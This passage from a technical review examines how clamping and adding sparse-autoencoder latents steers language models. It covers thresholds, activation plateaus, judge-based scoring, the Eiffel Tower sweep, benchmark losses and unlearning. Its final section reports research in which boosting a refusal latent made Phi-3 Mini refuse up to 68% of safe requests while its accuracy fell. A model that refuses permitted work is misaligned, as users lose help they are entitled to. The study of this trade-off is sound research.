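A made-up case shows what this does to a threshold. Let the log-odds start at −6 and rise by 1 per unit of strength. The probability of the behaviour is then 0.2% at strength 0, 2% at strength 2, 12% at strength 4 and 50% at strength 6. The rise is S-shaped, and it looks like a quiet stretch followed by a sudden effect, even though each unit of strength does the same thing to the log-odds. The threshold depends on the rise that the researcher asks for:

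| Required rise | Threshold when log-odds start at −6 |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 3.1 |
| 10 points | 3.8 |
| 20 points | 4.6 |

It also depends on the prompt. If the log-odds start at −3, a rise of 10 points needs a strength of only 1.2.

The refusal data are consistent with this. When *Look Before You Steer* raised $T$ from 0.05 to 0.20, the share of latents that never reached the threshold rose from 3% to 30% for the larger autoencoder at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Latents that moved the refusal rate more at a coefficient of 1 also tended to have lower thresholds (a rank correlation of −0.339). So clamping already had some effect at that coefficient, even though most latents were well short of the required 10 points.

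### Activation plateaus

There may still be a real threshold inside the model, and experiments with small changes to the residual stream partly support this. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the residual stream early in GPT-2 small, at the last token of short passages, and rotated it towards random directions while keeping its length constant. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. A flat region like this around a state the model actually produces is called an activation plateau.

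Adding a perpendicular vector of relative strength $r$ rotates the residual stream by $\arctan r$, so a 40° rotation corresponds to a relative strength of about 0.84. The Eiffel Tower latent worked best at about 0.5, or 27°, which would be well inside the plateau for a random direction in GPT-2. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models and layers differ and steering every token has more effect than steering only the last one.

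The proposed explanation is error correction. A model that represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions must tolerate small accidental overlaps between them, so its later layers should suppress signals below some cutoff and pass on stronger ones. A random change to the activations is spread over thousands of concepts and stays below the cutoff for each, whereas a change along one latent's direction is concentrated on a single concept and should cross the cutoff at a lower strength.

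Part of the flatness is a mathematical artefact, however. Heimersheim and Mendel measured the change in probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Any smooth quantity with its minimum at zero starts out flat. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a related result for cross-entropy, the average penalty for the probability a model gave to the actual next token. In their simplified model, it rises with small strengths as

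$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} V \alpha^2$$

where $V$ measures how unevenly the steering vector favours different tokens. A tenth of the strength does a hundredth of the damage, with no threshold anywhere.

Two findings suggest that plateaus are more than this. Heimersheim and Mendel repeated the experiment from random starting points with the same mean and covariance as real residual stream vectors. KL divergence then rose almost immediately, so the long flat stretch is specific to states that the model produces. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured the distance between the steered and unsteered residual streams after the last layer. This distance rose slowly and then jumped sharply, whereas in a smooth response it would grow in proportion to the push while the push was small. It rose most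 steeply at an average push of about 21 towards another real state and 26 towards a random one, compared with a typical residual stream vector length of 56.

They also built artificial states from autoencoder latents and found weaker plateaus around these than around real states. A sum of plausible latents evidently lacks something that makes the later layers robust. The robustness seen at low clamping strengths may therefore weaken as the clamp moves the residual stream away from a real state.

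The closest experiment to a clamp is in Lee and Heimersheim (2024), *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They pushed the residual stream at layer 6 along the decoder directions of single inactive latents, at every token. These pushes changed the output more than pushes of the same length in uniformly random directions. Against random directions with the same covariance as real activations, the result depended on the autoencoder. Latents from sparser autoencoders had more effect, and some others had less effect than the random directions. They also found a flaw in the earlier comparison between directions. Pushing towards another state subtracts part of the original one, and this subtraction alone changes the output. Heimersheim has since said he is less confident in the earlier finding that directions towards real states are especially sensitive, but the plateaus don't depend on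 that finding.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested more directly whether each latent has its own cutoff. In Gemma 2 9B, they rotated the stream at layer 2 towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two. Each time, they recorded the "plateau-breaking angle", the angle at which the change near the end of the model passed half of the smaller of the two maximum responses. If the model responds only to the overall size of a push, scaled for its sensitivity to each direction, an even mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a single direction. If each direction has an independent cutoff, the stream must be rotated further towards the mixture, because only part of the rotation counts towards each cutoff.

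They summarise the result in an exponent $p$, which is 2 in the first case and grows without limit as the cutoffs become independent. For two equally sensitive directions, their formula implies that an even mixture needs a push larger by a factor of

$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

Random directions gave a $p$ of 2.03, which means that a mixture needs about 0.5% more strength than a single direction. The decoder directions of the 33 most active latents gave 2.28, or about 4% more. Fully independent cutoffs would require 41% more. The latents' directions seem to be special to the model, but the effect is small. It could be larger than measured if the latents are imperfect. In a toy network with known concepts, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated away from them.

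The threshold depends partly on the chosen cutoff. A cutoff at half the maximum response gives a plateau-breaking angle for any rising curve, even a straight line, which has no plateau. The researchers first tried one cutoff for all directions but abandoned it because sensitivities differed by a factor of up to about 70. They also acknowledge that plateaus might reflect general robustness, or a tendency to pull unusual states back towards familiar ones, rather than the correction of errors in particular concepts.

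Plateaus, where a small perturbation has little measured effect, are most pronounced when many layers separate the perturbation from the measurement, so these experiments mostly perturb early layers. Researchers usually clamp latents in the middle layers or later, where fewer layers remain to dampen a small change. The evidence therefore supports gradual damping of weak perturbations, which could raise the strength at which a clamp first has a visible effect, but no experiment so far has found a fixed strength below which clamping a latent has no effect.

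## The range that gives coherent text about the concept

The clamping strength needed to bring a latent's concept into the text is often only slightly below the strength that makes the text incoherent. Finding the range between them requires a score that is low both when an answer leaves out the concept and when it no longer makes sense.

### Scoring an answer

Several recent studies use or adapt the scoring from the AXBENCH benchmark. The steered model answers an everyday instruction, and Wu and colleagues have a second language model, GPT-4o mini, judge the answer. The judge gives a 0, 1 or 2 for how well the answer includes the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

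$$H = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

which counts as zero if any of them is zero.

The judge rates each point separately because, when one prompt covered everything, answers that followed the instruction usually got good marks even if the concept was missing. Without the fluency score, a model could do well with disconnected words about the concept and the instruction.

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards the Eiffel Tower and asks it for a pancake recipe. Here are three made-up answers:

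| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A normal recipe that never mentions the tower | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A clumsy recipe for pancakes stacked like the tower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Eiffel pancake" repeated to the end | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The ordinary mean ranks the normal recipe first, because an unsteered model gets full marks on two of the three scores. A researcher who tuned the strength this way would conclude that the best strength is zero. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) found that the ordinary mean would have selected the unsteered model on real answers too. The harmonic mean ranks the clumsy recipe first. It also gives the repeated words zero, because a single zero score makes the whole mean zero, while the ordinary mean rates them as highly as the clumsy recipe.

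The harmonic mean for a single answer can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since every nonzero value is at least 1, an average of 0.4 over many answers means that at most 40% of them scored above 0.

None of the three scores measures whether an answer is true or useful, which needs a separate test such as benchmark accuracy. The judge is instructed to disregard how informative the answer is. In one example, Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B with a latent for positive sentiments, at 4 times its maximum, and asked it to explain natural selection. The model called natural selection "a resounding success" and praised the enthusiasm of its participants. The judge gave this answer 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency. The harmonic mean is 1.2, which is higher than the average of any method in the benchmark, including asking the model to bring in the concept.

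The ratings can be wrong. The same paper gives a cheerful passage about picnics and laughter as an example of fluent but irrelevant text. A different steering method produced the passage in reply to the same question. Its printed scores are 0 for the (positive) concept and 2 for relevance, which looks backwards. They match the previous example's scores, so they may be a copying error rather than a mistake by the judge.

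Later studies score the output differently. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) keeps the 0 to 2 scale but combines only the concept and fluency scores, because its model continues neutral opening phrases and has no instruction to follow. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has the judge compare each steered continuation with the unsteered one on a scale from 0 to 100. An unchanged continuation gets a neutral overall score of 50, so steering can score worse than no steering. This is impossible with the harmonic mean, because unsteered text already scores zero.

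### The Eiffel Tower sweep

The most detailed public account of the useful range comes from Louapre's project, which steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an Eiffel Tower latent. At layer 15 of 32, Louapre found only one latent that was clearly about the tower. According to Neuronpedia, the autoencoder has 131,072 latents, and this one is active on about one token in 14,000.

Its natural maximum of 4.77 seems to be a reliable reference point, because it wasn't set by a single odd passage. The next six highest activations are between 4.66 and 4.75, and all seven are on the last piece of the word "Eiffel" in passages that clearly refer to the tower.

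Louapre added the latent's decoder direction at every token, with coefficients from 0 to about 14. At each coefficient, the model answered 50 instructions from AlpacaEval, a public set of about 800, in up to 256 tokens. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, judged the answers. Louapre also measured automatically how improbable the text was under the unsteered model, how many of its three-token sequences were repeats, and whether it contained the word "eiffel".

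The output went through three regimes. The relative strengths below use a residual stream length of 15, the figure from the *Moby-Dick* text.

| Coefficient | Multiple of the natural maximum | Relative strength | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Below 1.0 | Below 0.33 | Almost the same as without steering: concept score of zero, other scores near 2 |
| 5 to 10 | 1.0 to 2.1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | Concept score rises, while instruction and fluency scores drop |
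| Above 10 | Above 2.1 | Above 0.67 | Concept score falls again and the other scores go to zero, with output such as "E E E E E" |

The range starts almost exactly at the natural maximum. Adding the direction at the strength produced by the clearest mention of the Eiffel Tower had almost no visible effect, much as Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. The main change came at coefficients of 7 to 9, where fluency and instruction following fell quite abruptly.

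The harmonic mean peaked at a coefficient of 8.5, which is 1.8 times the natural maximum and a little over half the length of the residual stream. At that strength, the scores averaged only about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. The harmonic mean averaged about 0.45, so at least 55% of the answers scored zero on at least one of the three, meaning they were not about the Eiffel Tower, did not follow the instruction or were not readable.

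The position of the peak is uncertain, because the curve was very noisy. Louapre gives a rule for how large a difference between two averages has to be before it is statistically significant, in units of the standard deviation:

$$d_c = \frac{1.96 \times 2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers in both groups. With 50 answers at each coefficient, $N$ is 100 and $d_c$ is 0.39. If about 40% of the answers have a nonzero harmonic mean, the standard deviation of the harmonic mean is roughly 0.6, so the scores of two coefficients have to differ by more than 0.2 to be told apart. A coefficient whose true score was 0.3 could easily have looked as good as the coefficient 8.5. The sweep shows only that the best coefficient is somewhere around 7 to 10.

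### The test on 400 prompts

Louapre then tested the coefficient of 8.5 on 400 AlpacaEval instructions, with answers of up to 512 tokens. For comparison, the unsteered model answered the same instructions with a system prompt telling it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response.

| | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 1.03 | Higher |
| Instruction | 1.35 | Higher |
| Fluency | 0.78 | 1.55 |
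| Harmonic mean | 0.44 | 1.67 |

The steered model's harmonic mean was about the same as in the sweep. This is reassuring, because the highest point on a noisy curve is often high partly by luck, and its score should then drop on a larger test. However, the concept score rose from 0.75 to 1.03, and the fluency score fell from 1.0 to 0.78. Longer answers may explain both changes, since an answer twice as long has more chances to mention the tower and to start repeating itself. On average, 27% of the three-token sequences in these answers were repeats.

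The score of 0.44 is lower than 1.0, the harmonic mean of the three separate averages (1.03, 1.35 and 0.78), because the harmonic mean is computed for each answer and then averaged. A zero on any of the three measures makes an answer's score zero, and the separate averages don't show how many answers had one. A model that always wrote mediocre answers could have the same separate averages as one that wrote a few excellent answers and many failures. The gap between 0.44 and 1.0 shows that the steered Llama was closer to the second case. In a list of future work, Louapre says that steering fails on about 20% of prompts, but at least 56% of the answers in this test must have had a zero. The 20% presumably refers to a later version of the method with other decoding settings.

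Correlations between the measurements also show the trade-off. Concept scores correlated negatively with instruction scores (−0.28) and fluency scores (−0.37), while instruction and fluency scores rose and fell together (0.80). The negative correlations probably understate the trade-off inside the useful range, because they include the highest coefficients, where concept and fluency scores fall together.

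The judge may have been too strict about the concept. Louapre notes that it sometimes gave no credit for mentions of Paris or of a large metal structure. An answer that gets no credit for the concept has a harmonic mean of zero, even though a reader might count it as a success. This could explain some of the gap between the steered and prompted models, since the prompted model had instructions to make its references clearly recognisable.

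These results come from one latent in one layer of one model. Steering two or eight Eiffel Tower latents together improved the overall score only slightly, so the low scores don't seem to result from an unlucky choice of latent. But a latent for a broader concept, such as a tone or a style, might behave differently, because it can affect an answer without interrupting it.

### Fourteen strengths on Gemma

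Wu and colleagues covered far more latents in less detail. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, using Neuronpedia's labels for the latents of public autoencoders. For each latent they tried 14 multiples of its maximum activation: five from 0.4 to 2 in steps of 0.4, five between 3 and 10, and then 20, 40, 60 and 100.

The model answered ten AlpacaEval instructions at each strength, using up to 128 tokens per answer. Five of the answers were used to pick the best strength for that latent, and the other five were used to score the latent.

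As the strength rose, the instruction score fell steadily for every steering method in the benchmark. The concept score rose and then fell in the earlier layers, as in the Eiffel Tower sweep, but in the later layers it mostly kept rising up to the highest strengths. A high concept score at high strength doesn't mean the text is still usable, because the judge is told to ignore grammar and coherence when rating the concept. A broken answer made of words about the concept can get a 2, though one made of meaningless fragments gets a 0.

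In AXBENCH, adding latents' decoder directions at their best strengths gave an average harmonic mean of 0.165, compared with 0.894 for prompting. At most one in six steered answers scored above zero, compared with up to 45% for the Eiffel Tower latent. Louapre points out that these two figures aren't directly comparable because the models, concepts and autoencoders all differ. There are also good reasons to think the AXBENCH figure understates how well a latent can steer at its best strength.

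One problem is that the strength is picked using only a small number of answers. At a strength where one answer in six scores above zero, five independent answers will all score zero about 40% of the time. The search might then choose a worse strength.

The spacing of the strengths can also hide a latent's useful range. The Eiffel Tower latent worked best between about 1.5 and 2 times its maximum, which this grid covers with points at 1.6 and 2. The gaps are wider at higher strengths. A latent with a useful range from 12 to 18 times its maximum would appear to have none, because the grid has no points between 10 and 20.

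Wu and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' low scores partly to poor labels. If the label is wrong, the model can write fluently about what the latent really represents and still get a concept score of zero at every strength.

### Clamping against adding

Louapre also clamped the Eiffel Tower latent to 8.5, the coefficient that had worked best for adding. Compared with adding, clamping raised the judge's concept score and the share of answers containing "eiffel", without harming instruction following or fluency. If anything, the comparison favored adding, because nobody had searched for the best value to clamp to. On Gemma, Wu and colleagues found that clamping did worse than adding. Its average harmonic mean was about 0.09, roughly half that of adding, even though they chose the best strength separately for each method.

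Under the two methods' formulas, clamping pushes less than adding only on tokens where the latent is already active, so any benefit of clamping for the Eiffel Tower latent must come from those tokens. Adding 8.5 on such a token could bring the total to about 13.3, well into the range where Llama's output collapsed. Clamping prevents this because it sets the total directly.

Louapre mentions this explanation but suspects that too high an activation might also trigger other latents that suppress the concept, which clamping would avoid. In support of this, clamping improved only the concept score. If it had mainly saved answers from collapse, fluency should have improved as well. This remains a guess because nobody has yet identified such latents.

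The Gemma result is harder to explain. At several times the maximum, the two methods differ by only a small fraction of the push, and a slightly different strength would make up for most of that difference, so a drop by half is much larger than the formulas imply. Wu and colleagues also noticed that clamping at low strengths affected the model much as high strengths did: the output contained more of the concept and followed the instruction less. This is odd because a weak clamp on an inactive latent should do almost nothing.

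The benchmark's published equation suggests a possible cause. It subtracts the encoder's raw output for the latent, without the step that sets inactive latents to zero, and that raw output can be well below zero. If it is −20 on some token and the latent's maximum is 5, a clamp at a strength of 0.4 should add a vector of length 2, but the equation as printed adds one of length 22. Weak clamps would then act like strong ones, which matches the reported results. The code may well include the missing step, in which case this explanation is wrong. If the code also omits it, the benchmark tested something other than clamping.

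The autoencoders could also have contributed to clamping's lower scores. For the 2B model, Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version with autoencoders trained on the base version. Clamping uses the encoder to compute the latent's current activation, while adding doesn't use the encoder, so a mismatch should hurt clamping more. Consistent with this, clamping scored further below adding on the 2B model (about 0.06 against 0.16) than on the 9B model (about 0.12 against 0.17), where the autoencoders were a better match. The models also differ in size, so this is weak evidence.

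Neither experiment shows that one method is better in general. The Llama result is more plausible given the formulas, but it comes from one latent at one strength. The Gemma result covers 2,000 latents, but the difference is too large for the formulas to explain.

### Question modes and an anger latent

Another sweep tested a subtler change in behaviour, the kind of question a model writes. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write one question about a topic, without specifying the kind. The model was steered towards one of seven kinds, which concerned criteria, causes, scope, consequences, implementation, evidence or alternatives. A judge model classified each question as the kind it fitted best, and gave its fluency and format a single score from 0 to 5.

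For all seven kinds of question, the share of questions that matched the target rose with the steering coefficient until, at higher coefficients, the fluency and format score fell. The share exceeded 0.9 for four kinds. For questions about causes, it peaked at about 0.7, but it was at most 0.44 at coefficients that kept the fluency and format score at 4.5 or above. Fluency also began to fall at lower coefficients for questions about causes and evidence than for the other kinds. Morise suggests that these questions need stronger steering because the unsteered model rarely asks them.

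The trade-off was much milder in Gemma 2 9B. With steering at layer 31, the share was at least 0.8 for every kind of question while the fluency and format score stayed at 4.9 or above. The task probably helps, because any of the seven kinds is a reasonable response to the prompt, so steering only has to change which one the model chooses. By contrast, steering towards the Eiffel Tower has to bring in a subject that doesn't belong in most answers. The outputs are also single questions, which leaves little room for repetitive loops.

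This method is similar to adding one latent, and less similar to clamping one. Morise combines the decoder directions of many latents (100 in the Gemma experiments) into one vector, with weights chosen to make the model's pattern of active latents resemble the pattern on the target questions. It also leaves out latents that would disturb the general pattern too much. At run time, the later layers receive a fixed multiple of this vector, as they do when a researcher adds a single decoder direction. But the method doesn't hold any latent at a set value, and the combined vector has no natural maximum. The sweep therefore supports the general shape of the trade-off but doesn't show which multiples of a latent's maximum are usable.

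In 2024, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind showed the same trade-off in *Activation Steering with SAEs*. They added the direction of an anger latent in GPT-2 XL at a single token of the prompt "I think you're". For a range of coefficients, they measured the share of continuations containing angry words and the model's prediction error on ordinary text with the same vector added. Larger coefficients increased the error, and also increased the share of angry continuations up to a point. That share was highest at a coefficient just over 30 times the latent's activation on the word "Anger", and the continuations there still seemed coherent.

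That multiple is far above the usable values for the Eiffel Tower latent, but the two aren't comparable. It is relative to the latent's activation on one prompt rather than its maximum over a dataset, and the intervention applied to only one token. The list of angry words was also crude, since it included "idiot" but not "fool".

### How wide the range is

The Eiffel Tower latent's useful range spans at most a factor of two in strength, from the first mentions at a coefficient of about 5 to the start of collapse at about 10. The part where the harmonic mean was near its best is narrower still. A later study found a similar width with another kind of vector. *Steerable by Design* (2026) steered Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with the difference between average residual streams on texts with and without a concept. The scores are averages over 100 concepts:

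| Strength | Concept score | Fluency and instruction (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Higher still | 0.04 |

Doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 made the concept somewhat more prominent but made most of the text incoherent. As in the later layers of Gemma, the concept score kept rising after the text became incoherent.

The same paper gives a reason to think that the range is narrow because the vectors are added to a model that was not trained with them. It also tested a model trained from the start to respond to a concept signal of adjustable strength. Doubling that signal from 3 to 6 raised the concept score from 0.37 to 1.31 and lowered the combined fluency and instruction score only from 1.30 to 1.19, so a model can evidently express a concept strongly and stay coherent if it has been trained to do so. These strengths are in different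 units from those in the table, but both comparisons double the strength.

In all of these experiments, more of the concept eventually meant reduced fluency or instruction following. The useful range of strengths was narrow for the Eiffel Tower latent and the Pythia vectors, and much wider for question modes in Gemma. Part of the difference comes from how a useful strength is defined. The Eiffel Tower latent has no useful range if the average answer must score at least 1 for the concept and 1.5 for fluency, but it has one around 8.5 if only a third of the answers must avoid a zero.

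Averaging across prompts can also make the usable range look wider than it is for any one prompt, because the best strength varies between prompts. Suppose steering worked perfectly for half of the prompts at coefficients from 7 to 9, for the other half from 9 to 11, and failed at all other coefficients. The average score would show steering working about half the time from 7 to 11, a range twice as wide as that of any single prompt. A low, broad peak could therefore come from mediocre answers to every prompt across the range or from good answers to different prompts at different strengths. To tell which, a researcher would have to test each prompt at every strength in the sweep, with enough samples at each strength to average out the randomness of the text.

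The width of this range is still largely unmeasured for clamping. Louapre's fine sweep varied the strength of an added steering vector and tested clamping at only one value. The clamping sweep on Gemma used widely spaced strengths and may have used a faulty formula. Anthropic published no scores across strengths for Claude 3 Sonnet, so it is unknown whether the Golden Gate Bridge latent would also have worked at 5 or 15 times its maximum activation.

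## Benchmark scores at positive and negative strengths

Clamping a latent can lower a model's scores on standard benchmarks substantially while its sentences still read normally, so reading a few outputs would miss the damage. Five months after the Golden Gate demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported benchmark scores for Claude 3 Sonnet at both positive and negative strengths.

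### Twenty-nine latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers steered the model with 29 latents from the largest of the three autoencoders, most of them about social bias or politics. They tested each latent at nine strengths between −20 and 20, a range they call arbitrary. They cite Templeton and colleagues for the method, so they presumably clamped each latent to multiples of its natural maximum, but they also describe the method as adding a constant. The difference matters at a strength of 0, their baseline, because clamping a latent to 0 would suppress it instead of leaving the model unchanged.

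The main benchmark was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, so guessing scores 25%. Accuracy was highest at strengths from −5 to 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge. If the Golden Gate Bridge latent behaves like these 29, the strength of 10 that made the model describe itself as the bridge probably also lowered its benchmark scores.

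Inside the range, steering still changed the model's answers on questions about bias and politics:

| Latent | What the researchers measured | Change from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | Up 50% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | Down 47% |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | From 32% to 50% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | From 25% to nearly 0% |
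| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | Up 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | Up 3.9% |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | Up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | Up 13% |

These seem to be percentage points, because Anthropic describes the fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%. Some side effects are larger than the intended effects. For example, the anti-abortion latent moved answers about immigration more than the immigration latent did. Prompting also had side effects. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) reports that instructions about abortion moved the share of anti-immigration answers between 16% and 51%. They moved the share of anti-abortion answers between 13% and 83%, a wider range than any latent in the table produced on its own topic.

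Clamping a latent can change a model's multiple-choice answers at strengths that would barely change ordinary text. If clamping multiplies an answer's odds by nine, it can raise that answer's probability from 25% to 75%, but a rare word whose odds rise by the same factor is still too rare for a reader to notice.

The appendix has one example of free text, from the gender bias latent. The prompt is to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". At a strength of 0, the model gives six completions, some with "she" and some with "he". At 5, it gives one completion with "she" and then explains why people use that pronoun for nurses, which is still on topic. At 12, it writes a greeting and discusses the shortage of men in elementary teaching, without completing the sentence or mentioning nurses. The reply at 12 is readable English apart from one typo, so a fluency score alone would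 barely reflect the failure.

### Whether all latents share one range

Anthropic was surprised that the range from −5 to 5 held for all 29 latents. For PubMedQA, the appendix says only that the latents "mostly" shared this range.

Nine strengths across 40 units are too few to show precisely where accuracy starts to fall. If they were evenly spaced, they were multiples of 5, and accuracy held at a strength of 5 but was lower at a strength of 10. These tests then couldn't distinguish a latent that starts to reduce accuracy at 5.5 from one that starts at 9.5. The spacing may have been finer near zero, but the limits could still differ considerably between latents.

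The latents are also alike, and all come from one layer of one model. Four are about gender and sexuality, three are about agreement, and two have nearly identical labels about republicanism, though a few concern other topics, such as refusal and Asian food. The comparison with the Eiffel Tower latent suggested that the highest tolerable multiple depends mainly on the size of a latent's maximum. If so, 29 latents with similar maxima would share a limit that might not apply to other latents.

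The researchers sampled ten answers per question, which gives a poor estimate for any single question. Over 1,000 questions, however, the sampling error is at most about half a percentage point. An error of that size could hide a small loss inside the range but not a collapse in scores.

Some losses did occur inside the range. The same post says in one place that steering there doesn't affect capabilities and in another that it has "relatively less impact". Steering with a neutrality latent lowered bias scores in all nine categories of the bias test but also slightly lowered the model's accuracy on it.

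A universal range of strengths seems unlikely, given experiments on other models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma 3 12B with three latents from the same layer, each at a coefficient of 2. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9% without steering to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with the three latents. Guessing would score 25%, so with at least two of the latents the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that answers broke down at such different strengths for different latents that the strength had to be calibrated separately for each one. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results on Llama 3.1 8B and found them sensitive to layer,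 strength and context.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured how much steering one latent disturbs others, using 300 latents in each of four models. Properties of a latent, such as how crowded its decoder direction is, partly predicted the disturbance. Latents with related meanings often have neighbouring directions, so 29 latents on a few related topics may well have more similar side effects than 29 random ones. However, Duan used very small pushes and didn't test where accuracy breaks down.

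### What a negative clamp does

A latent's activation is never negative, so no text can produce the value that a negative clamp sets. Suppose a latent's natural maximum is 5 and its activation on some token is 4. Clamping it to zero adds $-4\,d$, which removes the latent's contribution. Clamping it to a strength of −2 sets the activation to −10 and so adds $-14\,d$, which removes the contribution and pushes 10 units in the opposite direction. On a token where the latent is inactive, the zero clamp does nothing, but the negative clamp still adds $-10\,d$.

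It isn't obvious what a negative amount of a concept should mean. For the left-wing latent, it looks somewhat like the opposite of the concept, since Anthropic's model gave more anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers at −5 than at 5. These latents should be inactive on most exam questions, so strengths of −10 and 10 add vectors of equal length in opposite directions. Both can disrupt the later layers, which would explain why accuracy drops at strengths below −5.

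In the best-known case, clamping Claude 3 Sonnet's code-error latent to a large negative value made the model predict a faulty program's output as if the bug were absent. When Templeton and colleagues also added ">>>" to the end of the prompt, which signals a new line of code, the model rewrote the program without the bug. They warn that this second result depends on the details of the prompt. They don't report results with the latent at zero, so it is unclear whether these effects required a negative value or only the absence of the error signal.

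Subtracting a latent's direction can also reduce a behavior without eliminating it. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) did this in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model with a latent for checking an answer in several ways. On problems from a mathematics competition, these checks fell from 13 to 9 per response.

### Zero against negative values in Gemma

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) compared clamping latents to zero with clamping them to negative values. They wanted to make Gemma 2B fail questions from a test of hazardous biology knowledge. They kept only the 172 of 1,273 questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which largely excludes lucky guesses.

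Their main example is a latent at layer 9 for evolution and natural selection, and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The correct option was A. They clamped the latent only on tokens where it was already active and left it alone everywhere else. The clamp values are raw activations. The latent's maximum was 10.88 on the biology questions but only 2.6 on a web-text sample of the same size, so the same clamp is a very different multiple depending on the reference dataset:

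| Clamp value | Multiple of the maximum on biology questions | Multiple of the maximum on web text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Option A above 99% |
| −5 | −0.5 | −1.9 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | −0.9 to −1.4 | −3.8 to −5.8 | Probability moves from A to C |
| −18 to −20 | −1.7 to −1.8 | −6.9 to −7.7 | Option C above 99% |

At strengths below −20, the answer stayed the same, but the model's added prediction error on web text rose by several orders of magnitude from a tiny starting value. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not drop at any strength down to −30.

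Setting the latent to zero probably failed because other latents and the reconstruction error still carried the information the model needed. The negative clamp worked, but it probably didn't remove knowledge. A model without the relevant knowledge should spread its probability across the options, but this one put more than 99% on a wrong option. When the researchers reordered the options, the clamp made the model answer incorrectly in 19 of the 24 orders. For other latents and questions, this number ranged from 2 to 24.

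The method partly explains the lack of side effects, because a clamp that acts only where a latent is active does nothing to a geography question that never activates it. The unrelated questions were also a lenient test. There were only 97, and the researchers had again chosen ones that the model got right in every order, whose answers mild damage is least likely to change. Anthropic's −5 and Farrell and colleagues' −30 are therefore not comparable as safe limits, even after converting the units.

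Clamping many latents at once had larger side effects. The researchers clamped 10, 20 or 50 biology latents in Gemma 2 2B and compared the result with a method that retrains the model to forget. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping reduced performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than retraining did, although it seemed to add less prediction error on web text.

They also tested whether the latents' own directions mattered by keeping the rule for when to intervene but pushing along the directions of random latents. This made forgetting much weaker in Gemma 2 2B, but in the older Gemma 2B the random directions worked about as well as the real ones. In the older model, the biology latents may have served mainly to detect biology questions, and any large push may have been enough to spoil the answer. The bat example comes from that model. Randomly chosen latents that were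 active on the bat question did worse than the biology latents, but that comparison also changed which tokens the clamp affected.

### Stronger refusal in Phi-3 Mini and Llama

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues used positive clamps to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They found a refusal latent at layer 6 by checking which latents were active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Their clamp values are raw activations, and they report that the text most often began to change at values above 10.

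| | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Wild Guard includes requests disguised as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems that the model solves in writing.

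Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased correct refusals on Wild Guard by about 5 points. It also increased wrongful refusals of safe requests by 28 points and lowered scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 points on GSM8K.

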